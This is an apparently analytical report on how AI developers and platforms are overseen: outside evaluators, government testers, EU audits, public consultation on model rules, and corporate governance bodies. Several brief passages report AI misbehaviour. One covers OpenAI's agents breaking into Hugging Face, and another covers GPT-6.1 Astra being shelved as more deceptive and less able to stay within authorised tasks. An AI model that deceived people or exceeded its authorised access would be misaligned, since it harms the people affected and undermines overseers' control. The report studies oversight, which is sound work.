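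**Scope and time.** After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. They had 18 working days between them to cover the roughly 17,600 actions alleged in the attack, or nearly 1,000 per researcher per day. Software can help investigators sort such records, but the agreement would still limit them to the seven questions.

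**Payment.** In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. Anthropic is paying Faculty, although *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic's own announcement said evaluation should not work this way. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the client. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose their evaluators, and giving up that choice would matter as much as changing how evaluators are paid.

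Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised something similar. But in private, both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but readers may need the details a company considers secret to judge a risk.

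The companies' positions have since diverged somewhat. Anthropic told Reuters that established evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may state when it has made large cuts. OpenAI's stated terms are better on this point than those Anthropic applies to new firms, because a sign-off right lets a company stop a report entirely, while under OpenAI's terms readers can at least learn that something is missing.

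Access does not oblige a developer to respond to an evaluator's findings, even published ones. Unless a contract or law requires a response, the developer can ignore a recommendation without explaining why, and the evaluator's only remedy is publicity. The evaluator is then in effect a consultant to the developer, however much it has seen.

### Government testers in London and Washington

The main agreements between AI companies and government testers have also been voluntary. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its AI institute access to major new models before and after release. That institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

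Outside testers have sometimes had deep access. UK AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it let testers try protection systems before they went live, and that deeper access helped them find more sophisticated weaknesses. These findings probably made the models safer. But a company generally wants to fix weaknesses in its own safeguards, so its cooperation doesn't show what would happen if the testers wanted to delay a profitable release.

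Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can withhold a model from an evaluator. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's account that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. The institute still had its expertise, but it had no right to see the model. By contrast, under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses it access to a model.

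American testers have more political weight, but outsiders know less about their rules. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, a 2026 executive order provides for a "voluntary" government preview of certain models before anyone else receives them, and the threshold for which models count is classified. The preview gives the government information, but any power to stop a release would have to come from other law.

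The government has also declined to publish its framework for reviewing these models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent groups on the left and right have jointly asked for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The Information reported, before the framework was complete, that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for the reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. Secrecy may be justified for a test that would help someone build a weapon, but it is harder to defend for something as basic as what happens when a model does badly.

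Testers also need independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. If the White House can influence its findings, a favourable report on a model is less convincing, even when the testers had excellent access.

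### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of safety tests stopping a release involved a company's internal tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

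In this case, OpenAI would have launched in October by default, but test results changed that because the company had set itself a standard and chose to follow it. It could have lowered the standard or launched anyway, and no outside evaluator is known to have had the authority to prevent that. Such self-restraint can protect the public as well as a veto does on a given day, but it lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

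Outsiders can sometimes prompt a change. After METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI extended the monitoring, although METR had no power to order this.

### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than these voluntary arrangements. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, many of which use AI to recommend posts and videos. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions.

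The act sets several terms that AI developers negotiate privately. Auditors must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and their fee may not depend on the result. They must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, they also recommend specific measures, and the platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. The platform must justify any recommendation it rejects and describe any alternative. It may cut confidential material from the public version, but the regulators receive the full text.

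This duty to answer is still consultation between auditor and platform, because the platform can refuse the auditor's recommendations. But the European Commission reads the refusal and can fine the platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act, so the auditor's opinion can lead to a penalty, though not automatically. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, so the act has removed only part of the conflict of interest.

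Early assessments have criticised the audits. Yoo cites Holznagel (2025) and Solarova and colleagues (2026) for the finding that formal audit reports can remain weak when nobody has specified the criteria, the relevant evidence or the tests for systemic risks. A platform's duty to reduce a broad risk, such as harm to public debate, is much harder to audit than its duty to publish a list of advertisements. Auditors who lack an agreed test may check whether the platform has a procedure but not whether the procedure works.

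The act also lets researchers obtain data independently of the platform's auditor. To study systemic risks, academics can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can require the platform to hand over non-public data. The platform may object within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers researchers' bulk access to data that is already public on the platform.

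In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, its first fine under the act, for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for violations concerning its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The decision shows that a right to data can be enforced, but it came about two years after the Commission opened proceedings. A researcher studying an election would have needed the data long before that. The regulator's binding control here is over information, so researchers who find that a recommendation system promotes dangerous material must still persuade the platform or the Commission to address it.

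### Ways to make an audit bind

An audit has binding force when someone has fixed in advance what follows from a bad result and the audited organisation cannot waive it.

The most direct method is to make a satisfactory audit a condition of release. The EU's Code of Practice sets a similar condition. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that signatories must finish assessing and reducing a model's systemic risks two weeks before they put it on the European market, and may release it only if those risks are acceptable. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to decide whether it has met them. Requiring an outside auditor's approval would make this a real check, provided the developer could not switch to a more lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw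 accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. They also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, so that a developer could not rely on last year's approval after retraining its model.

A law can instead make an audit finding trigger action by a regulator. In the invented city, the rule might be that the department must suspend the welfare model if it wrongly flags more than 10 percent of honest applicants in any district. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent in one district, the department would have to suspend it even if managers disagreed. A fixed limit leaves little room for excuses, but a badly chosen measure could fail to trigger it, just as New York's median-score test can miss a disparity at an employer's real cutoff. A more flexible rule would send the auditor's full report to a regulator with the power to suspend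 the model, which would let the regulator use judgement but could also cause delay.

Insurers can require an audit before they cover a developer, or charge more after a bad one. This works only if the developer needs the cover and the price difference is large enough. If fixing a fault would save €2 million in premiums but delay a release worth €30 million, a developer that considers only money will pay the higher premium. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks, so Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude such risks, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that want public contracts.

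Public buyers can also write audits into those contracts. The city could refuse to pay for the welfare model until an auditor confirmed acceptable error rates in every district, and reserve the right to cancel if later audits found worse results. A large health service or defence ministry could ask for much more than a single city, because a developer would be less willing to lose it as a customer. But the power belongs to the buyer, not to the auditor or the applicants. A welfare department in a hurry to start can waive its own clause, unless the council must approve the waiver or applicants can enforce the contract in court.

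## Public input and voting run by AI and platform companies

Auditors usually test a system against criteria that someone else has written. A few AI and platform companies have asked the public to help write the criteria, and some have promised to obey the decisions of voters or an independent body. Because the companies designed these arrangements, outsiders' influence depends heavily on whether the company can withdraw its promise and on steps that outsiders take no part in, such as editing their proposals.

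### How public statements reached an Anthropic model

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and learns to prefer the answers that fit them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the American public write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

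A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography, though not by race, which the firm's tools could not track. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in Polis, an online tool for gathering opinions from large groups. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants then contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. One rejected statement would have had the AI report illegal activity.

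To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a "group-aware consensus" score:

score = share of group A likely to agree × share of group B likely to agree

If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 99 percent of one group but only half of the other agree, it is about 0.50, even if the first group is large enough to give the statement overwhelming support overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The score reduces this danger for people who vote differently from the majority on many statements, but does much less for a small minority whose members are spread across both groups.

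The cutoff was 0.723, so the first statement in the example would have just missed it. The researchers set the cutoff by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought a list of similar length was more likely to work in training. They merged overlapping statements and turned each into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

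They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The one trained on Anthropic's own principles served as a baseline, which made the effect of public input unusually easy to see. The two did almost equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability, which those principles had stressed. It was also more willing to answer some contested factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

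Public input therefore changed a model, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) points to the same gap in research on the method. The participants also never decided what the model should do when their principles conflict, which left that to the model.

Much less of the public's constitution reached a product. The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic said in March 2024 that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the company's own. If about 47 of the 95 ideas were missing from Anthropic's constitution, one adoption gives a conflict uptake rate of about 2 percent. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic didn't necessarily oppose the ideas its constitution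 left out, and it may have used others without saying so.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025). *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller process.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each received five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec itself. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers.

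The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure measures how much participants already agreed with OpenAI's rules, as one of its models interpreted them. In Barry's terms this agreement is luck, because it would have been just as high if OpenAI had ignored every participant. If the company compared answers two at a time, random rankings would also have matched the participants' choices about half the time.

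OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. However, a researcher could not read all the comments from a much larger survey.

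Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, product plans and practical limits. The company had said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions, especially platform-level rules. It did not show participants the final proposals, so they could not correct a misreading of what they wanted.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidance on political content, rejected a proposal to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal on erotica. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes the proposals on tailored political content and erotica as both deferred.

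Calculating a full conflict uptake rate would require a list of every proposal that went against OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's account does separate "clarifications", which state more clearly what the company says it already meant, from changes of principle. Clarifications may improve a model's behaviour, but they are weak evidence that participants have power because they don't conflict with the company's stated aims. By August 2025, participants had won no changes in the two areas that OpenAI singled out as unadopted.

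OpenAI may have been right to hold back in both areas. Participants judged single conversations, without considering how a campaign might send tailored messages to millions of voters or how erotica might affect children's safety. But that is also a weakness of the survey, since OpenAI chose the prompts and could have asked participants about these risks. To its credit, OpenAI published the data, so other researchers can test whether its proposals matched what people wrote.

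### Meta's Community Forums

Meta ran its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. In a 2022 forum, about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual spaces. In October 2023, another forum asked about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave.

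The two surveys show how discussion changed participants' opinions, but not whether participants influenced Meta's policy. The forums probably produced better-considered advice than a survey of first reactions, which helps a company that wants to know what the public would think after learning about an issue. But the forums were advisory, so a company that already knew the public's informed view and disagreed with it could still refuse to follow it.

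### Why companies consult, and why they stop there

*Going public*, by Groves and three co-authors, examines why labs share so little power, drawing on interviews with 12 industry practitioners and experts. The interviewees generally believed that participation could make AI better for society. They also said it was expensive, scattered among teams that did not coordinate, and open to accusations of exploiting participants, and that labs had little incentive to publish what they did. General-purpose models posed a further problem because their developers can't easily say which people to invite, whereas a bank that scores loan applications knows who its applicants are. The interviews took place before Anthropic's exercise, so they describe earlier practice, when participation gave the public no power to decide.

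Companies have since made a reasonable case for starting with consultation. Nobody had a tested method for turning thousands of opinions into rules that a model can learn. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to deploy whatever the public wrote, it would have committed itself to principles that might conflict, and it couldn't have measured how well the model followed them. A trial builds the skills and software that any later vote would need, and little is lost if it fails. Huang and colleagues also released their data and code so that others could criticise and improve the method.

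Companies also hope that consultation will make their rules more legitimate. OpenAI argues that a published Spec gives the public something definite to criticise, and that feedback helps keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In its August report, OpenAI was more cautious, acknowledging that people may find a process with many automated steps hard to interpret, which could make the process less legitimate.

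Critics accuse organisations of participation-washing when they take credit for involving people but give them no real influence. The charge can also cover organisations that benefit from participants' ideas and labour while giving little in return. This criticism only partly fits these exercises. Anthropic and OpenAI described their methods and limitations in detail, which a company interested only in appearances would have little reason to do. But OpenAI also summarised its survey by saying that people "largely agree with the Spec", which readers could easily mistake for public approval of a document that participants were never asked to assess as a whole.

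If these exercises are justified as a way to build capacity, participants should gain authority as the methods improve. But neither company is known to have promised to obey the result of a later exercise. Both remain at or below the first level above unilateral control on the Democracy Levels scale.

### Promises that a company can take back

Some companies have gone further and agreed to obey a decision they may dislike. This is revocable self-binding if the company can later withdraw the promise. The promise can still affect the company's decisions in the meantime, particularly if breaking it would be slow, public or expensive. But a company may prefer to abolish the body that made a decision if obeying it would badly hurt the company's interests, so a record of obeying less harmful decisions reveals little about how the company would respond to such a decision.

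| Arrangement | What it decides | Who can change or override it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012 | Policy changes, if turnout exceeded 30 percent | Facebook, whenever turnout was lower |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Whether individual posts stay up; it only advises on policy | Meta can reject policy advice and decides whether to renew the board's funding |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills most seats on the company's board | The founders and employees, acting together |
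| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Whether a release must wait, and for what safeguards | The nonprofit board that appoints it, within commitments to two states |

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009, users protested a change to Facebook's terms of service, and the company responded by promising them a vote on future changes. Any proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments would go to a ballot. The result would bind Facebook if more than 30 percent of active users voted, and would otherwise be advisory.

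| Vote | Proposal | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms drafted after the protest | About 666,000 | 74% in favour | About 60 million | Facebook adopted them |
| June 2012 | New data use policy | About 343,000 | 87% against | About 270 million | Facebook adopted it |
| December 2012 | Policy changes that included an end to user votes | About 669,000 | 88% against | About 300 million | Facebook adopted them |

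The first vote went the way Facebook wanted, so it is no evidence that users had power. The other two went against the company, which went ahead anyway both times, a conflict uptake rate of zero out of two. After the final vote, Facebook abolished the voting system even though 88 percent of voters wanted to keep the existing policies.

Turnout in that vote, held in late 2012, was about 0.07 percent. To bind the company, about 300 million people would have had to vote, nearly the population of the United States at the time. The threshold was a share of all users, so it had risen from about 60 million votes in 2009 as the site grew. The rule also gave Facebook's supporters no reason to vote, since a vote in favour raised turnout and helped the other side's votes to count.

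Facebook could fairly argue that fewer than 600,000 objectors did not represent a billion users. A smaller turnout requirement might have given control to whichever group organised best. The company could have asked a few thousand randomly chosen users, whose views would have been more representative, but it went back to inviting comments.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, later renamed Meta, tried again with a smaller body of experts, the Oversight Board. The board began work in 2020 and includes academics, journalists and people from civil society. According to Dawn, it takes selected appeals from users about posts. Its rulings on those posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not.

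A ruling on a post can therefore overturn Meta's default decision. However, Meta has accepted binding control only over whether to restore or delete individual posts, which costs it almost nothing. It has not accepted binding control over changes to its rules, which can affect billions of users and a great deal of revenue.

Meta's own figures on the board's advice are more detailed than the 74 percent in the board's annual report, but no better at measuring influence. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes for Meta that it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta sorts 89 of them by status:

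| Status | Transparency | Policy | Enforcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| In progress | 2 | 34 | 13 | 49 |
| Long term | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| No further updates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only six of the 43 policy recommendations in this group were complete, compared with half of the 16 on transparency. This may be because policy changes take longer. "In progress" can cover anything from a finished draft to a vague intention, and the categories do not show which changes Meta had already planned.

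A better test came in January 2025, when Meta announced an overhaul of its policies. Among other changes, it removed restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship. Meta's Oversight Board had no power to block the changes. In April, when the new rules were already in force, it criticised them and made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports.

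Meta also funds the board through a separate trust, which protects members from losing their pay over a single ruling. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* says that the board's co-chairs have joined the managers who oversee its strategy, budget and operations. This gives the board more control over how it spends Meta's money, but Meta still decides whether to provide more when the current funding runs out.

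### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, so it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust of people with no financial stake in the company. The Trust is based on a special class of shares, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

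Those shares let the Trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. This gives it binding control over appointments, but its control over models is indirect. The Trust chooses directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide what to build and release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's share filing expressly denies the Trust any authority over strategy or daily management. If the Trust objected to a launch, its main remedy would be to replace directors and hope that the new ones acted in time.

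The Trust has not always had a majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the Trust was entitled to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant since May. The Trust had therefore chosen three of the sitting directors and shareholders the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

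The company must warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which could let the Trust act before a decision is final. But the Trust's founding agreement was not public at that point, so outsiders could not check the full rules. Trustees also choose their own successors, so users and others affected by Claude have no vote.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that the sale will leave it with about $117 billion after costs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects most directors, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote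 only on limited matters.

The new structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want faster profits, since the founders can outvote all of them. It protects the Trust less well against the founders. Anthropic originally said that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust under the new structure. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and president, so the managers whom the Trust indirectly oversees have a large say in whether it keeps its authority. The need for employees' agreement is a real obstacle only if employees are willing to oppose their leaders.

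KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes plans for the eventual departure of Anthropic's founders. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make a sudden takeover of the board harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

So far no public case shows the Trust forcing Anthropic to do something its managers opposed. It may have influenced them quietly, or they may have agreed with it. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts cited in the article also note that the company has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit.

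### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI's history shows that a body with full legal authority may still have to reverse a decision if the consequences are too damaging. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to reverse its decision because it could not run the company without them (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

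An overseer that a company can't remove can also harm the company. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Fried, a critic of the arrangement, told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Such cases give companies a reason to keep the ability to withdraw from their own promises.

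OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release. This power is narrower than the one the old board used against Altman, but it applies directly to models. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the business. The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and at the time of the restructuring most of that board also sat on the board of the business. Directors who wanted a profitable launch could therefore pressure the committee or replace its members.

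They would not be entirely free to do so, because OpenAI made commitments about the committee's authority to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose acceptance it needed for the restructuring. If the company weakened the committee, either office could object and perhaps go to court. Facebook's users had no comparable outside support in 2012, when the company alone decided whether to keep letting them vote.

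## Consultation by public agencies and in AI design projects

In most documented cases, outsiders consulted by public agencies or participatory design projects have only given advice, usually on a system whose purpose others had already decided. One might expect outsiders to have more influence in these settings than at AI companies, because public agencies answer to elected politicians and many researchers who run participatory design projects sincerely want to share power.

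### Two surveys of participatory projects

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described participatory work on an AI system. It recorded what stakeholders could influence, who chose them and how they took part.

| What stakeholders could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface, such as how the system explains its results | 80 |
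| Give input on the model's type, variables, objective or decision threshold | 8 |
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the sample, because a research team that residents had persuaded not to use AI would probably never have published a paper on participatory AI. The other figures are harder to attribute to the sample. Project leaders chose the stakeholders in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68, they gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-playing, and 57 of those projects consulted people only once.

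The researchers behind these projects often regretted this. Some told Delgado and colleagues that grants, semester-long projects and the pressure to publish left them no time to build lasting relationships with communities. One said "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

A more recent public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, presented in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks more encouraging. The largest group, 39 projects, is community-led, followed by co-design with 26 and participatory governance with 22. Only six are public consultations. Participants most often help with formulating the problem (85 projects), governance (72) or evaluation (57). They take part in model training in 16 projects and in model development in nine.

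The two surveys differ mainly because they sampled different things. Delgado and colleagues searched computer science publications, where a typical project is a research team's own design exercise. The atlas draws on public, civic and humanitarian work, and includes a project only if public documents describe a way for stakeholders to influence decisions. That rule excludes projects that only tested a product on users, which Delgado and colleagues would have counted among their 80 if their authors called them participatory. The atlas also relies mostly on sources in English and German, and four countries account for 71 of its 131 records. Mushkani warns against reading its counts as estimates of how common each kind of project is.

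The two studies also coded different things. The atlas lists every stage at which a project documents participation, so a single workshop on defining the problem can count as participation in problem formulation. Delgado and colleagues looked more closely at which design decisions were open to discussion. The "community-led" label also calls for careful interpretation. Volunteers who build a speech recogniser for their own language are its developers, so their control over it is little evidence of whether outsiders can control a system that a company or agency runs. The atlas's "co-governance" category, which contains three projects, sounds closer to that kind of shared control.

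Neither survey measured whether participation changed what a system does. Both relied on documents, most of them written by people involved in the projects, and neither compared the finished system with the one its developers would have built without participation.

### Company practice and the guidance it ignores

Companies consult stakeholders for different reasons than official guidance gives. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments and international bodies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

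Only 11 percent of the practitioners said they involved stakeholders to give agency to the people affected, while 58 percent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs. They mostly took "stakeholders" to mean customers and users. Although 28 percent said their system affected the general public, only 4 percent had involved the public. Similarly, 32 percent said it affected people who don't use it, but 11 percent had involved them. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which usually happen after the company has decided what the system is for.

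None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its intended users or other affected people. Eight said stakeholders' wishes could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The survey percentages are approximate, because three-quarters of the sample came from a paid research panel and practitioners reported on their own work. If anything, practitioners have a reason to overstate how much they consulted.

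### A ledger for tracing what participants changed

Mushkani has also proposed a way to provide the missing evidence of influence. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* describes a digital ledger in which each contribution, such as a complaint or a rating, gets a permanent identifier. When developers change the system, they name the contributions that prompted the change and attach a test that anyone can repeat on later versions.

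Suppose residents discussing an AI tool that draws proposed street designs notice that its pictures omit continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would record the complaint, the developers' fix, and a test made up of prompts and scoring rules for checking the paths. If an update removed the paths again, the test would fail. A representative of the residents could then issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause that function until the developers repair it. Residents whose tests keep catching faults could also earn credits towards payment.

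The repeatable test is the most useful part, because it protects a concession after the consultation ends. In the invented city, it would show whether retraining the welfare model had undone a change that the residents' panel had won. The voucher is weaker than it sounds, because it binds an organisation only if the organisation has agreed to honour it or is required to by contract.

So far Mushkani has only checked that the format can hold the necessary records. Of the proposal's four example projects, all in urban planning, three only partially documented the link between contributions and changes, and the fourth didn't document it at all.

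### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried much harder than most agencies to consult people before using a risky model. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. City officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of real errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

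The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council did not. This advisory body had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the Council had three concerns:

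- Variables such as year of birth would discriminate by treating age as a sign of fraud.
- Processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the small share of irregular applications, which the Council put at about 3 percent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

City staff removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but they continued with the project. The city had intended to use the variables it removed, so the Council had real influence on the model's inputs, but it did not change the model's purpose.

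**The first tests.** In May 2022 the city found that its initial model was biased against migrants and men. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. How unfair a model looks depends on the measure, however, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows with the results for the first model:

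| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first measure but Dutch applicants worse by the second, since it was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch applicants. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on the other, so the city could not avoid the choice with a technical fix.

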